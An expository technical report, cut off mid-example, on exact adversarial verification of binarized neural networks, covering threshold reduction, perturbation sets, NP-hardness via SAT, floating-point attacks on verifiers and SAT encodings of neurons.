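# Exact adversarial verification of binarized neural networks with ±1 activations

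## What is a binarized neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A binarized neural network (BNN) has hidden neurons that output only +1 or −1. Its weights are usually +1 or −1 too, though some definitions also allow 0, which means a missing connection. A BNN stores each weight and intermediate result in one bit, while ordinary networks commonly use 32. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, put the memory saving at a factor of 32. Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, report growing use of BNNs in edge computing, where a small device such as a camera or a drone processes its own data instead of sending it to a data centre.

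Neural networks of every kind, including BNNs, can change their answer after a tiny change to the input. A classifier may mistake a stop sign for another sign after changes to a few pixels that a person would not notice. A change chosen to cause such an error is called an adversarial perturbation. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* that a binarized network need not keep the properties of the full-precision network it replaces. Testing many altered images may uncover errors but cannot rule them out. Verification aims either to prove that no change in a permitted set alters the predicted class for a given input, or to find one that does. Because each hidden neuron of a BNN has only two possible outputs, this is a finite combinatorial problem that solvers can in principle settle exactly, though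 the computation may take very long.

### How a layer computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. In a BNN, the numbers pass through several hidden layers and then an output layer. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) divides a hidden layer into three operations.

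Every neuron first forms a weighted sum of its inputs x and adds a constant, the bias b, which gives y = w·x + b. The second operation, batch normalization, shifts and rescales this number:

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation measured during training, and α and γ are numbers that the network learned. The last step is the sign activation, which returns +1 when z is zero or more and −1 when z is negative. These ±1 values are the inputs to the next layer.

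Once training is over, all these constants are fixed, and the last two operations collapse into a comparison with a single threshold. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 holds exactly when

w·x ≥ θ, where θ = μ − b − σγ/α.

If α is negative, the inequality reverses. Umuroglu, Fraser and colleagues (2016) restore the usual direction in *FINN*, a system for running BNNs on reprogrammable chips, by flipping the signs of that neuron's weights. If α is zero, the neuron always outputs the sign of γ. Otherwise, the neuron computes sign(w·x − θ), where w·x − θ is the pre-activation, a weighted sum plus a bias that already includes batch normalization.

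With ±1 inputs and weights, the sum w·x is an integer, so rounding θ up to the next integer doesn't change any output. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with two inputs, weights (1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. The sum x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 for the input (−1, 1) and +1 for the other three. One integer replaces five real-valued parameters, which removes a source of rounding errors.

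The output layer computes one weighted sum plus bias for each class and applies no sign activation. These sums are the scores, and the network predicts the class with the largest score. Some definitions, including the one in Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, then convert the scores into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the predicted class. Convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights to every patch of an image, also compute weighted sums, and the same reduction to thresholds applies to them.

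### Why multiplication becomes counting

The product of two ±1 numbers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Conti, Schiavone and Benini (2018), in *XNOR Neural Engine*, store +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0. Multiplication then becomes the logical operation XNOR, whose result is 1 exactly when its two input bits are equal. If c of the n positions of x and w agree, the remaining n − c differ, and

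w·x = c − (n − c) = 2c − n.

For x = (1, −1, 1, 1) and w = (1, 1, −1, 1), two of the four positions agree, so the weighted sum is 2·2 − 4 = 0. A chip therefore needs no multiplier. It applies XNOR to whole strings of bits and counts the ones, an operation called popcount. It can also skip converting the count c to the sum 2c − n, where n is the number of positions, because w·x ≥ θ is equivalent to c ≥ (θ + n)/2, and a designer can compute the right-hand side in advance. Umuroglu and colleagues measured how many lookup tables, the basic logic cells of their chip, each operation used. Counting 128 bits took 376 lookup tables, while adding signed numbers took 759. The threshold comparison took 6, while batch normalization followed by a sign took 40 plus two dedicated arithmetic blocks.

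The counting form is also useful for verification. A neuron outputs +1 when at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights, and this kind of "at least k" condition is a cardinality constraint, which logic solvers can handle. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) define a neuron this way, with true-or-false variables instead of ±1. The formula x = 2b − 1 converts a bit b to its ±1 value x.

The sum of 0 in the example above shows why the sign activation needs a stated value at zero. This report uses sign(0) = +1 throughout, as do Courbariaux and colleagues, *FINN*, and recent theoretical work such as *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026). Under the opposite convention, the neuron in the example would output −1, so a proof obtained under one convention may not hold for a device that follows the other. The polynomial form of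 the sign activation leaves the value at zero open, which matters for exact verification. The choice doesn't affect a neuron with an odd number of inputs and zero bias, because its pre-activation is a sum of an odd number of ±1 terms and therefore cannot be zero.

### Training

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This fails with the sign activation because a tiny change in a pre-activation almost never changes the output. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the computed gradient is zero.

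Courbariaux and colleagues address this with the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the true sign function, while the backward pass treats it as the identity between −1 and +1 and as constant outside that interval. If g is the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, the estimated gradient with respect to its pre-activation r is g when |r| ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise. Performance was significantly worse without the cutoff at 1.

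The weights need a similar device. During training, each weight is stored as a real number between −1 and +1, and the network computes with its sign. If a stored weight is 0.03 and an update subtracts 0.05, the stored value becomes −0.02 and the binary weight flips from +1 to −1. The same update would change a stored weight of 0.80 to 0.75, leaving the binary weight at +1, but the change is kept and later updates add to it. After training, only the signs remain, and a verifier examines these signs and the thresholds.

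Binarization reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task and the size of the network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Courbariaux and colleagues obtained test errors of 0.96% and 1.40% in two experiments, against 0.94% for a full-precision network they list for comparison. Umuroglu and colleagues trained binary and full-precision versions of the same three-hidden-layer network on MNIST. The binary version's error was 6.58%, against 2.70% for full precision, with 128 neurons per layer, and 1.17% against 0.91% with 4,096. Their BNNs needed between 2 and 11 times as many parameters to match a full-precision network. The gap was wider on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the best fully binarized network Umuroglu and colleagues cite was right on its first guess for 51.2% of images, and a partly binarized one for 65.5%. All these results date from 2016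 or before.

### What is often not binary

Few BNNs are binary from end to end. The most common exception is the input. A colour photograph has three brightness values per pixel, each typically an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, so the first layer has to add up integers. Courbariaux and colleagues keep the weights binary and split the input by bit position. The layer computes one sum for each of the eight positions, multiplies these sums by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and adds the results. They regard the extra computation as minor because images have few input channels compared with the hidden layers. The output scores are the other common exception, since ranking ten classes takes more than one bit per class.

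Both arrangements occur in *FINN*. Its digit classifiers take black-and-white images of 28 × 28 bits and return ten bits, one of which marks the predicted class. Its network for colour images takes 24 bits per pixel and returns ten 16-bit numbers. Other designs keep whole layers in full precision. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a verifier for such mixtures. Biases and normalization parameters are real numbers in nearly every design, but in the hidden layers after the first they reduce to integer thresholds.

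### Perturbation sets and the score margin

To verify anything, one must first say what the adversary may do. The perturbation set contains all the inputs the adversary may choose, and it usually consists of everything within a given distance of a clean input x̄, an input that the network classifies correctly. There are several ways to measure the distance:

- The max-norm distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. A limit of ε lets the adversary change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.
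- The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All pixels draw on a shared budget, so a large change in one leaves less for the rest.
- The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ. It suits binary inputs, where a coordinate either flips or stays.

Flipping a ±1 input changes that coordinate by 2, so k flips give a Euclidean distance of 2√k but a max-norm distance of 2 regardless of k. A max-norm limit below 2 permits no flips, and a limit of 2 permits every possible input. The Hamming distance, k, is therefore the informative measure on binary inputs. Most work on grey-scale or colour images uses the max-norm.

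Often the perturbation set must also contain only valid inputs. Narodytska and colleagues require integer pixel values within the range of a real image. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses values between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/q, where q is a whole number. A perturbation set can also be defined by something other than distance. Goyal and Dutta study occlusion, in which the adversary covers a rectangle of the image and picks the pixel values inside it.

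A network is robust at x̄ if it assigns the correct class to every member of the perturbation set. To turn this yes-or-no question into a calculation, take the correct class and one rival class and subtract the rival's score from the correct one's. The result is the score margin. A positive margin means that the correct class beats that rival, and a negative one means misclassification. The scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, and so is their difference, apart from a constant. Verification against one rival then takes the following form:

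minimize the score margin f(h) over all inputs x in the perturbation set,

where h denotes the outputs of the last hidden layer when the network runs on x.

If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at x̄. If it is negative for any rival, the input that attains it is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. Definitions differ on a minimum of exactly zero, which means two classes tie. Kim and Luedtke count a tie as correct, while Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues require a margin above zero.

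Verification requires only the sign of the minimum margin, so a solver can stop once it finds an input with a negative margin or proves that every margin in the set is at least some positive number. Kim and Luedtke, who reverse the signs and state the problem as a maximization, distinguish this verification problem from the full optimization problem.

The same approach covers other properties. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues describe verification in general as the search for an input that meets one condition, such as lying in the perturbation set, while the network's output meets a second, undesirable condition. Narodytska and colleagues use their method to check whether two networks agree on all valid inputs, a question that arises when an engineer has compressed a network and wants to know if it still behaves the same way.

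### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons makes these definitions concrete. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1, and

h₁ = sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

h₂ = sign(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

f = h₁ + h₂ + 1.

The score margin f could come, for example, from a correct class with score h₁ + 1 and a rival with score −h₂. The clean input is (1, 1, 1), and the adversary may flip a limited number of coordinates, so the perturbation set is a Hamming one. Each pre-activation is a sum of three odd numbers and hence never zero, and f can only be −1, 1 or 3, so neither the convention for sign(0) nor the treatment of ties affects the answer. There are eight possible inputs:

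| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Flips | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

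If the adversary can flip at most one input, the smallest margin is 1, so the network is robust. If it can flip at most two, the smallest margin is −1, which it reaches only by flipping x₁ and x₂ to give (−1, −1, 1).

We can also prove the one-flip result without the table. A single flip lowers the first pre-activation from 3 to 1 at worst, so h₁ stays at +1 for every input in the set. Such a neuron is called stable. Only h₂ can change, so f is at least 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

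### Exact verifiers, incomplete verifiers and attacks

Filling in such a table is a crude form of exact verification. An exact verifier, given enough time, proves robustness whenever it holds and finds a counterexample whenever it does not. It is sound, because its proofs are never wrong, and complete, because it always reaches an answer eventually. If it hits a time limit first, it may return no result. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues classify methods based on logic solvers and integer programming as exact.

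An incomplete verifier is not guaranteed to reach an answer, usually because it is designed for speed. It replaces the minimization with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original, so the relaxation's minimum is never above the true minimum. If this lower bound is positive, the network is robust over the inputs being checked. If it is negative, the network may make an error on one of them, or the bound may be too loose.

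The small network shows this failure when the adversary can change x₁ and x₃ but x₂ stays at 1. Bounded separately, each hidden neuron can output −1. The first does so when x₁ and x₃ are both −1, and the second when x₁ is −1 and x₃ is +1. Adding the two worst cases gives a lower bound of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the method cannot determine whether the network is robust. But the two cases require opposite values of x₃, so they never occur together. The four relevant rows of the table show a true minimum of 1, so the network is robust against this adversary.

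An attack searches the perturbation set for an input with a negative margin, and every margin it computes is an upper bound on the minimum. The fast gradient method, for instance, moves each input coordinate in the direction that appears to raise the error. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that set, as conclusively as an exact verifier would, but an error may still exist if the attack fails. Suppose an attack on the small network may make two flips and tries x₃ and then x₁. The margin stays at 3 after the first flip and drops to 1 after the second. The attack ends at (−1, 1, −1) without finding an error, although flipping x₁ and x₂ would have produced one. Narodytska and colleagues call such searches incomplete as well, so the literature uses the word both for verifiers that can miss a proof of robustness and for attacks that can miss an error.

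## Why do ±1 activations allow exact answers, and how hard are they to compute?

Exact answers are possible because the hidden neurons of a BNN have only finitely many joint states and because, in most BNNs, a computer can add up the inputs to each neuron as integers, without rounding. In the worst case, however, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

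### Finitely many states, even for continuous inputs

N hidden neurons have at most 2ᴺ joint states. The scores depend on the input only through the last hidden layer, so they take finitely many values even if the inputs vary continuously.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer outputs +1 on one side of a flat boundary in the input space and −1 on the other. Together these boundaries cut the space into regions. Within a region every first-layer output is constant, so all later outputs are constant too. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, also prove a converse, that two hidden layers with real-valued weights can represent any function that is constant on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. One hidden layer is not always enough when there are two or more inputs.

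Suppose the small network defined earlier takes three real inputs, and the adversary may change each by up to ε from the clean input (1, 1, 1). The first pre-activation, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, can then fall to 3 − 3ε, and the second, x₁ + x₂ − x₃, to 1 − 3ε.

- Up to ε = 1/3, neither can become negative, and the margin stays at 3.
- Between 1/3 and 1, only the second can, and the smallest margin is 1.
- Above 1, the adversary can choose x₃ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ = 1 − ε. Both pre-activations equal 2 − 2ε, which is negative, and the margin is −1.

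The network is therefore robust exactly when ε ≤ 1. The perturbation set contains infinitely many inputs, but we had to consider only four combinations of h₁ and h₂. In a larger network, a verifier can take each combination of first-layer outputs and use linear programming, an efficient method for linear inequalities, to check whether any permitted input produces it, but the number of combinations makes this difficult.

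### Sums without rounding

If the inputs lie on a grid, the first hidden layer can use integer sums and thresholds, as the later hidden layers do. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, present EEV, a verifier that rounds every pixel to a multiple of a step s, with s = 1/255 for ordinary 8-bit images. Every weighted sum of pixels is then s times an integer, and dividing the threshold by s leaves a comparison between integers. For a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, the integer is at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 in absolute value, which any processor handles exactly.

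If batch normalization in the output layer multiplies each class's score by a different real number, the difference between two scores is no longer an integer plus a constant. EEV uses one multiplier for all classes, so comparing two scores again means comparing an integer sum with a threshold. This did not reduce accuracy in the case Jia and Rinard report. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with the shared multiplier classified 55.22% of test images correctly, compared with 54.74% for one with separate multipliers and 52.04% for one with no normalization in the output layer.

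### How rounding defeats a guarantee

Ordinary networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where rounding loses the 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders for speed, so the same network can return slightly different scores on different machines.

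A verifier usually analyses an idealized network that computes with real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use the difference. They trained ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact on paper and uses a commercial integer-programming solver. The attack has three steps:

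1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust. The search aims for a brightness at which a further reduction of less than 10⁻⁷ would change the verdict.
2. Within the perturbation set of the darkened image, find an input whose score margin is almost the smallest possible. Because the image is barely robust, this margin is positive but tiny.
3. Add random changes of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input. Keep the changes that lower the margin as the real software computes it, and stop when the margin is negative.

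The result is an input that the running network misclassifies, in a set where the verifier reported that no such input exists. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution in the PyTorch library. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, and at least once on every implementation. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the successes.

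The attacker chooses the brightness to put the image at the edge of robustness, so these numbers don't show how often a guarantee fails on ordinary images. But a guarantee against an adversary has to cover inputs that the adversary constructs. Verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 isn't safe either. Jia and Rinard point out that nothing guarantees the verifier's error is smaller than that gap.

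An attacker who supplies the network can also exploit rounding. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) describes networks built so that their actual robustness differs from what a verifier computes. In an MNIST network, Szász and colleagues hid a component that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the component reliably.

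### Which binarized networks keep the problem

Jia and Rinard's attack relies on continuity. As an image changes gradually, the margin of an ordinary network passes through every value between positive and negative, including values so small that a rounding error can change their sign. The margin of the small BNN jumps from 1 to −1, so an error of 10⁻⁷ can't change its sign. Jia and Rinard therefore identify BNNs as a family of networks for which sound and complete verification is available.

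This protection disappears if the inputs are continuous. The score margin still changes in jumps, but a first-layer pre-activation can now be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1, −1), no bias, and inputs 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 has an exact sum of 0, so it should output +1. In double precision the sum is about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, because binary floating point can't store any of the inputs exactly, and the neuron outputs −1. An error this small would barely change the score of an ordinary network, but here it flips a neuron. If all inputs are multiples of 0.1, the designer can avoid the error by storing them as integers, in this case 3, 1 and 2.

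Networks that mix binarized layers with real-valued ones have the same weakness. Amir and colleagues built their verifier for such networks on Marabou, a framework that combines logical search with real-number arithmetic. In 2020, Jia and Rinard observed that all verifiers of this type then in use calculated in floating point to save time.

Batch normalization can reintroduce the problem even in a network whose inputs and activations are all integers. If a device normalizes each sum in floating point while the verifier uses the integer threshold, they may compute different activations for a sum that lies exactly on the threshold. The device should therefore use the same integer thresholds that the verifier checked. Yang and colleagues avoid the issue by requiring integer biases from the start. Integer-programming solvers used for verification also usually work in floating point, so experiments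 with them have to allow for a numerical margin.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The question "Does some permitted input make this BNN err?" is in NP because such an input is a certificate, and running the network once checks it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

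Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, stated that verifying BNNs whose connections and biases all have weight +1 or −1 is NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta give an explicit construction. It starts from Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause requires at least one of its entries to be true. For example:

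(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

To turn this into a BNN, represent true as +1 and false as −1 and let a, b and c be the inputs. A clause with three entries becomes a neuron that adds them up with a bias of 2, and "not" becomes a weight of −1:

u₁ = sign(a + b + c + 2)

u₂ = sign(−a + b − c + 2)

u₃ = sign(−a − b + c + 2)

If all three entries of a clause are false, the pre-activation is −3 + 2 = −1 and the neuron outputs −1. If at least one is true, the pre-activation is at least −1 + 2 = 1 and the neuron outputs +1. One more neuron checks that all the clauses hold. With m clauses it computes

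y = sign(u₁ + … + uₘ − (m − 1)).

When every clause is true, the sum inside the brackets is m − (m − 1) = 1. A single false clause lowers it to −1. So y is +1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, and some input produces y = +1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A variable that doesn't occur in a clause has no connection to that clause's neuron. The network has one neuron per clause plus the output, so it takes little longer to write down than the formula. A fast method for finding an input with y = +1 would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

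The same construction shows that robustness is hard to decide. In the example, setting all variables to false violates the first clause, so u₁ = −1 and y = −1. Take this as the clean input, let the adversary flip any number of coordinates, and use the score margin

f = (m − 1) − (u₁ + … + uₘ).

This margin is −1 if the input satisfies the formula and at least 1 otherwise. Flipping only b gives u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = +1 and f = −1, so the example network isn't robust. In general, the network is robust exactly when the formula has no solution. (If the all-false assignment satisfies the formula, we already know it is satisfiable.) Verification is therefore hard even with a single hidden layer.

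An input that causes an error is a short certificate that a network is not robust. Robustness is harder to certify because the claim covers every permitted input. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some robust networks have no short certificate of robustness.

### When a restricted adversary makes it easy

Goyal and Dutta analyse three problems. The first, described above, is finding a ±1 input that produces a given output. The other two concern occlusion by a fixed-size rectangle that the adversary may place anywhere on the image.

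If the adversary can choose each covered pixel separately, with values from 0 to 255, the problem is also NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta let the rectangle cover the whole image and add a first layer that turns pixels brighter than 127.5 into +1 and darker ones into −1. These values are the inputs to the network built from a SAT formula. Their argument that the problem belongs to NP uses a certificate of ±1 inputs, which doesn't cover grey-scale images, but for whole-number pixel values the repainted image can serve as the certificate.

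If all covered pixels must have the same colour c, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For a fixed position of the rectangle, the pre-activation of first-layer neuron k is mₖc + qₖ, where mₖ is the sum of its weights on the covered pixels and qₖ collects everything else. As c increases, this expression changes sign at most once, at c = −qₖ/mₖ. A first layer with N₁ neurons therefore has at most N₁ such breakpoints, which divide the range of c into at most N₁ + 1 intervals. The network's output is constant inside each interval, so a verifier can run the network once per interval and once per breakpoint for every position of the rectangle.

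In the small network, painting x₁ and x₂ with the colour c while x₃ stays at 1 gives h₁ = sign(2c + 1) and h₂ = sign(2c − 1), so the breakpoints are c = −1/2 and c = 1/2. The margin is −1 for c < −1/2, 1 for −1/2 ≤ c < 1/2, and 3 for c ≥ 1/2, so any colour below −1/2 causes an error.

Goyal and Dutta's published procedure tests only the breakpoints and one value below the smallest, which misses cases where mₖ is negative. For example, if c replaces only x₃, then h₂ = sign(2 − c), which is +1 at the breakpoint c = 2 and −1 immediately above it, but the procedure tests no value in the interval just above 2. The margin there is still positive in this network, but another network's only error could be in the missed interval. Also testing a point inside every interval fixes the procedure and at most doubles the work. The procedure still runs in polynomial time, because one run of the network takes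 about as many operations as the network has weights. Goyal and Dutta's running-time formula instead multiplies the widths of all the layers, which would grow exponentially with depth.

With 8-bit grey-scale images, a verifier could try all 256 colours, so the analysis of breakpoints is more useful for explaining why verification becomes hard. A uniform colour is one number, and N₁ neurons can divide its range into at most N₁ + 1 intervals. If d numbers vary independently, the number of regions can grow like N₁ to the power d. This is still polynomial for a colour with red, green and blue components, where d = 3. When every covered pixel can vary independently, d grows with the size of the rectangle, and the adversary has enough independent choices to encode the variables of a SAT formula.

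A limit on the number of flipped inputs has a similar effect. With 784 binary inputs and at most two flips, the perturbation set has 307,721 members, and a computer can test them all. For any fixed number of flips, the size of the set is polynomial in the number of inputs, so testing every member takes polynomial time. But with 784 inputs and up to ten flips, the set has more than 10²² members, which is too many to test in practice.

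### What an exact verifier promises

If an exact verifier finishes, its answer is correct for the network as specified, barring software bugs, which machine-checked proofs can guard against. However, it may take a long time to finish. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a particular network will take, and solvers often finish far sooner.

Cheng and colleagues asked whether any input could make a traffic-sign network give high scores to two classes at once, and found that the solving time depended heavily on how high the scores had to be. The network had 2,352 binary inputs and three hidden layers of 500 neurons. For scores of 18%, 30% and 40%, their solver found such an input in under 11 minutes. At 95%, it proved in 31 minutes that none existed. At 60%, it had no answer after 90 minutes, and they suspect that this level is close to where the answer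 changes from yes to no. With 1,000 neurons per layer, their basic method ran out of memory on a machine with 250 GB.

How a network is trained can affect verification time more than its size does. Jia and Rinard tested EEV on 40 MNIST images with a limit of one hour per image. EEV took an average of 2,443 seconds on one convolutional network, and some runs reached the limit. It took an average of 0.005 seconds on a network with the same architecture that was trained with an extra penalty favouring thresholds the solver can handle easily. That network's accuracy on unaltered test images was 96.26%, compared with 98.88% without the penalty.

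## How do logic solvers prove that no perturbation changes the output?

A logic solver proves robustness by contradiction. The verifier writes a formula that can be satisfied exactly when some input in the perturbation set makes the network err, and the solver searches for values of the variables that satisfy it. Any such values describe a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exist, the network is robust on that set. Translating a network into a formula reverses the NP-hardness construction, which turned a formula into a network. Narodytska et al. and Cheng et al. independently developed translations from networks to formulas.

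### From weighted sums to counts

As before, +1 stands for true and −1 for false, and a neuron outputs +1 when at least k of its n inputs agree with their weights, where k is (θ + n)/2 rounded up. A literal is a variable or its negation. Take the literal xⱼ where the weight is +1 and the literal "not xⱼ" where it is −1. Each literal is then true exactly when the input agrees with its weight, so the neuron's output h has a purely logical definition:

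h is true exactly when at least k of the literals l₁, …, lₙ are true.

A weight of 0 removes a literal from the list. A negative scale in batch normalization turns "at least k" into "at most b", which is the same as requiring at least n − b of the negated literals. Both hidden neurons of the small network have three inputs and a threshold of 0, so k is 3/2 rounded up, which is 2:

h₁ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true.

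h₂ is true exactly when at least two of x₁, x₂ and "not x₃" are true.

The output layer also reduces to counting. When the verifier subtracts one class's score from another's, the terms with equal weights cancel and the others double. Narodytska and colleagues give an example with the scores h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 and −h₁ + h₂ + 0.2. The first class wins when h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.35. Since h₁ − h₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, both literals, h₁ and "not h₂", must be true. In the small network, an error requires the margin f = h₁ + h₂ + 1 to be negative, which happens only when h₁ and h₂ are both −1 (false).

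The last part of the formula describes the adversary. The small network's clean input sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to true, so at least two of them must stay true if the adversary can flip at most one, and at least one must stay true if it can flip at most two.

Grey-scale pixels need several variables each. If a pixel may take the values 100 to 103, Jia and Rinard write it as 100 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃, where each t counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Extra clauses force the true ones to come first, so that every brightness has a single representation. Each t has the same weight as the pixel, so the first layer still only counts literals. Large perturbations require more computation because the number of variables grows with the range. For their robustly trained networks, Jia and Rinard round pixels to multiples of a step slightly larger than twice the perturbation limit. A pixel can then reach at most two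 rounded values, so one variable is enough. On MNIST the step is 0.61 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves three brightness levels.

### Writing a count as clauses

An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses. Three of them express "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃":

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃)

This encoding of "at least k of n" needs one clause for every choice of n − k + 1 literals. For a neuron with 200 inputs and k = 100, that is about 9 × 10⁵⁸ clauses.

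Narodytska and colleagues avoid this explosion with a sequential counter, which goes through the literals one at a time and stores intermediate counts in new variables. The variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. There are two ways for this to happen. Either j of the first i − 1 literals were already true, or j − 1 of them were and the next one is true as well:

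r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1))

The neuron's output is r(n, k). For h₁ the counter works as follows:

r(1, 1) = x₁

r(2, 1) = x₁ or x₂

r(2, 2) = x₁ and x₂

h₁ = r(3, 2) = r(2, 2) or (x₃ and r(2, 1))

On the input (1, −1, 1), r(2, 1) is true and r(2, 2) is false. Since x₃ is true, h₁ is true. Each equation turns into at most four short clauses. The last one, for example, becomes

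Four clauses make h₁ true exactly when r(2, 2) is true or x₃ and r(2, 1) are both true: (not h₁ or r(2, 2) or x₃), (not h₁ or r(2, 2) or r(2, 1)), (h₁ or not r(2, 2)), and (h₁ or not x₃ or not r(2, 1)).

A counter needs up to n·k variables, so the neuron with 200 inputs now takes up to 20,000 variables and 80,000 clauses. This is manageable for one neuron, but Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Their formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. Some encodings grow more slowly. A cardinality network, which is based on sorting circuits, needs on the order of n(log k)² variables and clauses. Jia and Rinard tried it on a few of their networks and did not find it consistently faster, which they attribute to the small thresholds in those networks.

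Cheng and colleagues represent each neuron as a circuit that applies XNOR and counts the ones, and add another circuit that detects the undesired behaviour. Together, the circuits have a single output, which is always 0 if the behaviour never occurs. Tools from chip design then convert the combined circuit into clauses.

Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so such a circuit repeats many partial counts. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ give the same weights to x₁ and x₂, so the circuit can count these two literals once and pass the result to both neurons. If p neurons have the same weights on q inputs, sharing the count saves (p − 1)·q inputs to the counting circuits, or 2 in this example. Cheng and colleagues call this factoring. They prove that finding even one group with the largest possible saving is NP-hard, and that good approximations are also hard to find. Their program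 therefore uses a greedy method. For each neuron in turn, it picks the group with the largest saving it can find and excludes that group's weights from later groups.

Factoring more than halved the solving time for the three easier queries about the traffic-sign network, to between 4 and 5 minutes. Each query about the network with 1,000 neurons per layer, on which the basic method had run out of memory, now took less than 10 minutes. The query at a score of 60% still timed out, and the proof at 95% took about 10 minutes longer than before, even though factoring had made the formula smaller.

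### How the solver searches

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one has to be true. This may determine many other variables. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has a conflict. It traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it, adds a clause that forbids this combination, and undoes some of its guesses. If a conflict arises when no guesses are in force, the formula has no solution.

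To see this on the small network with a limit of one flip, take the three clauses above for "at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃". An error needs h₁ to be false, so at most one of the three may be true:

(not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

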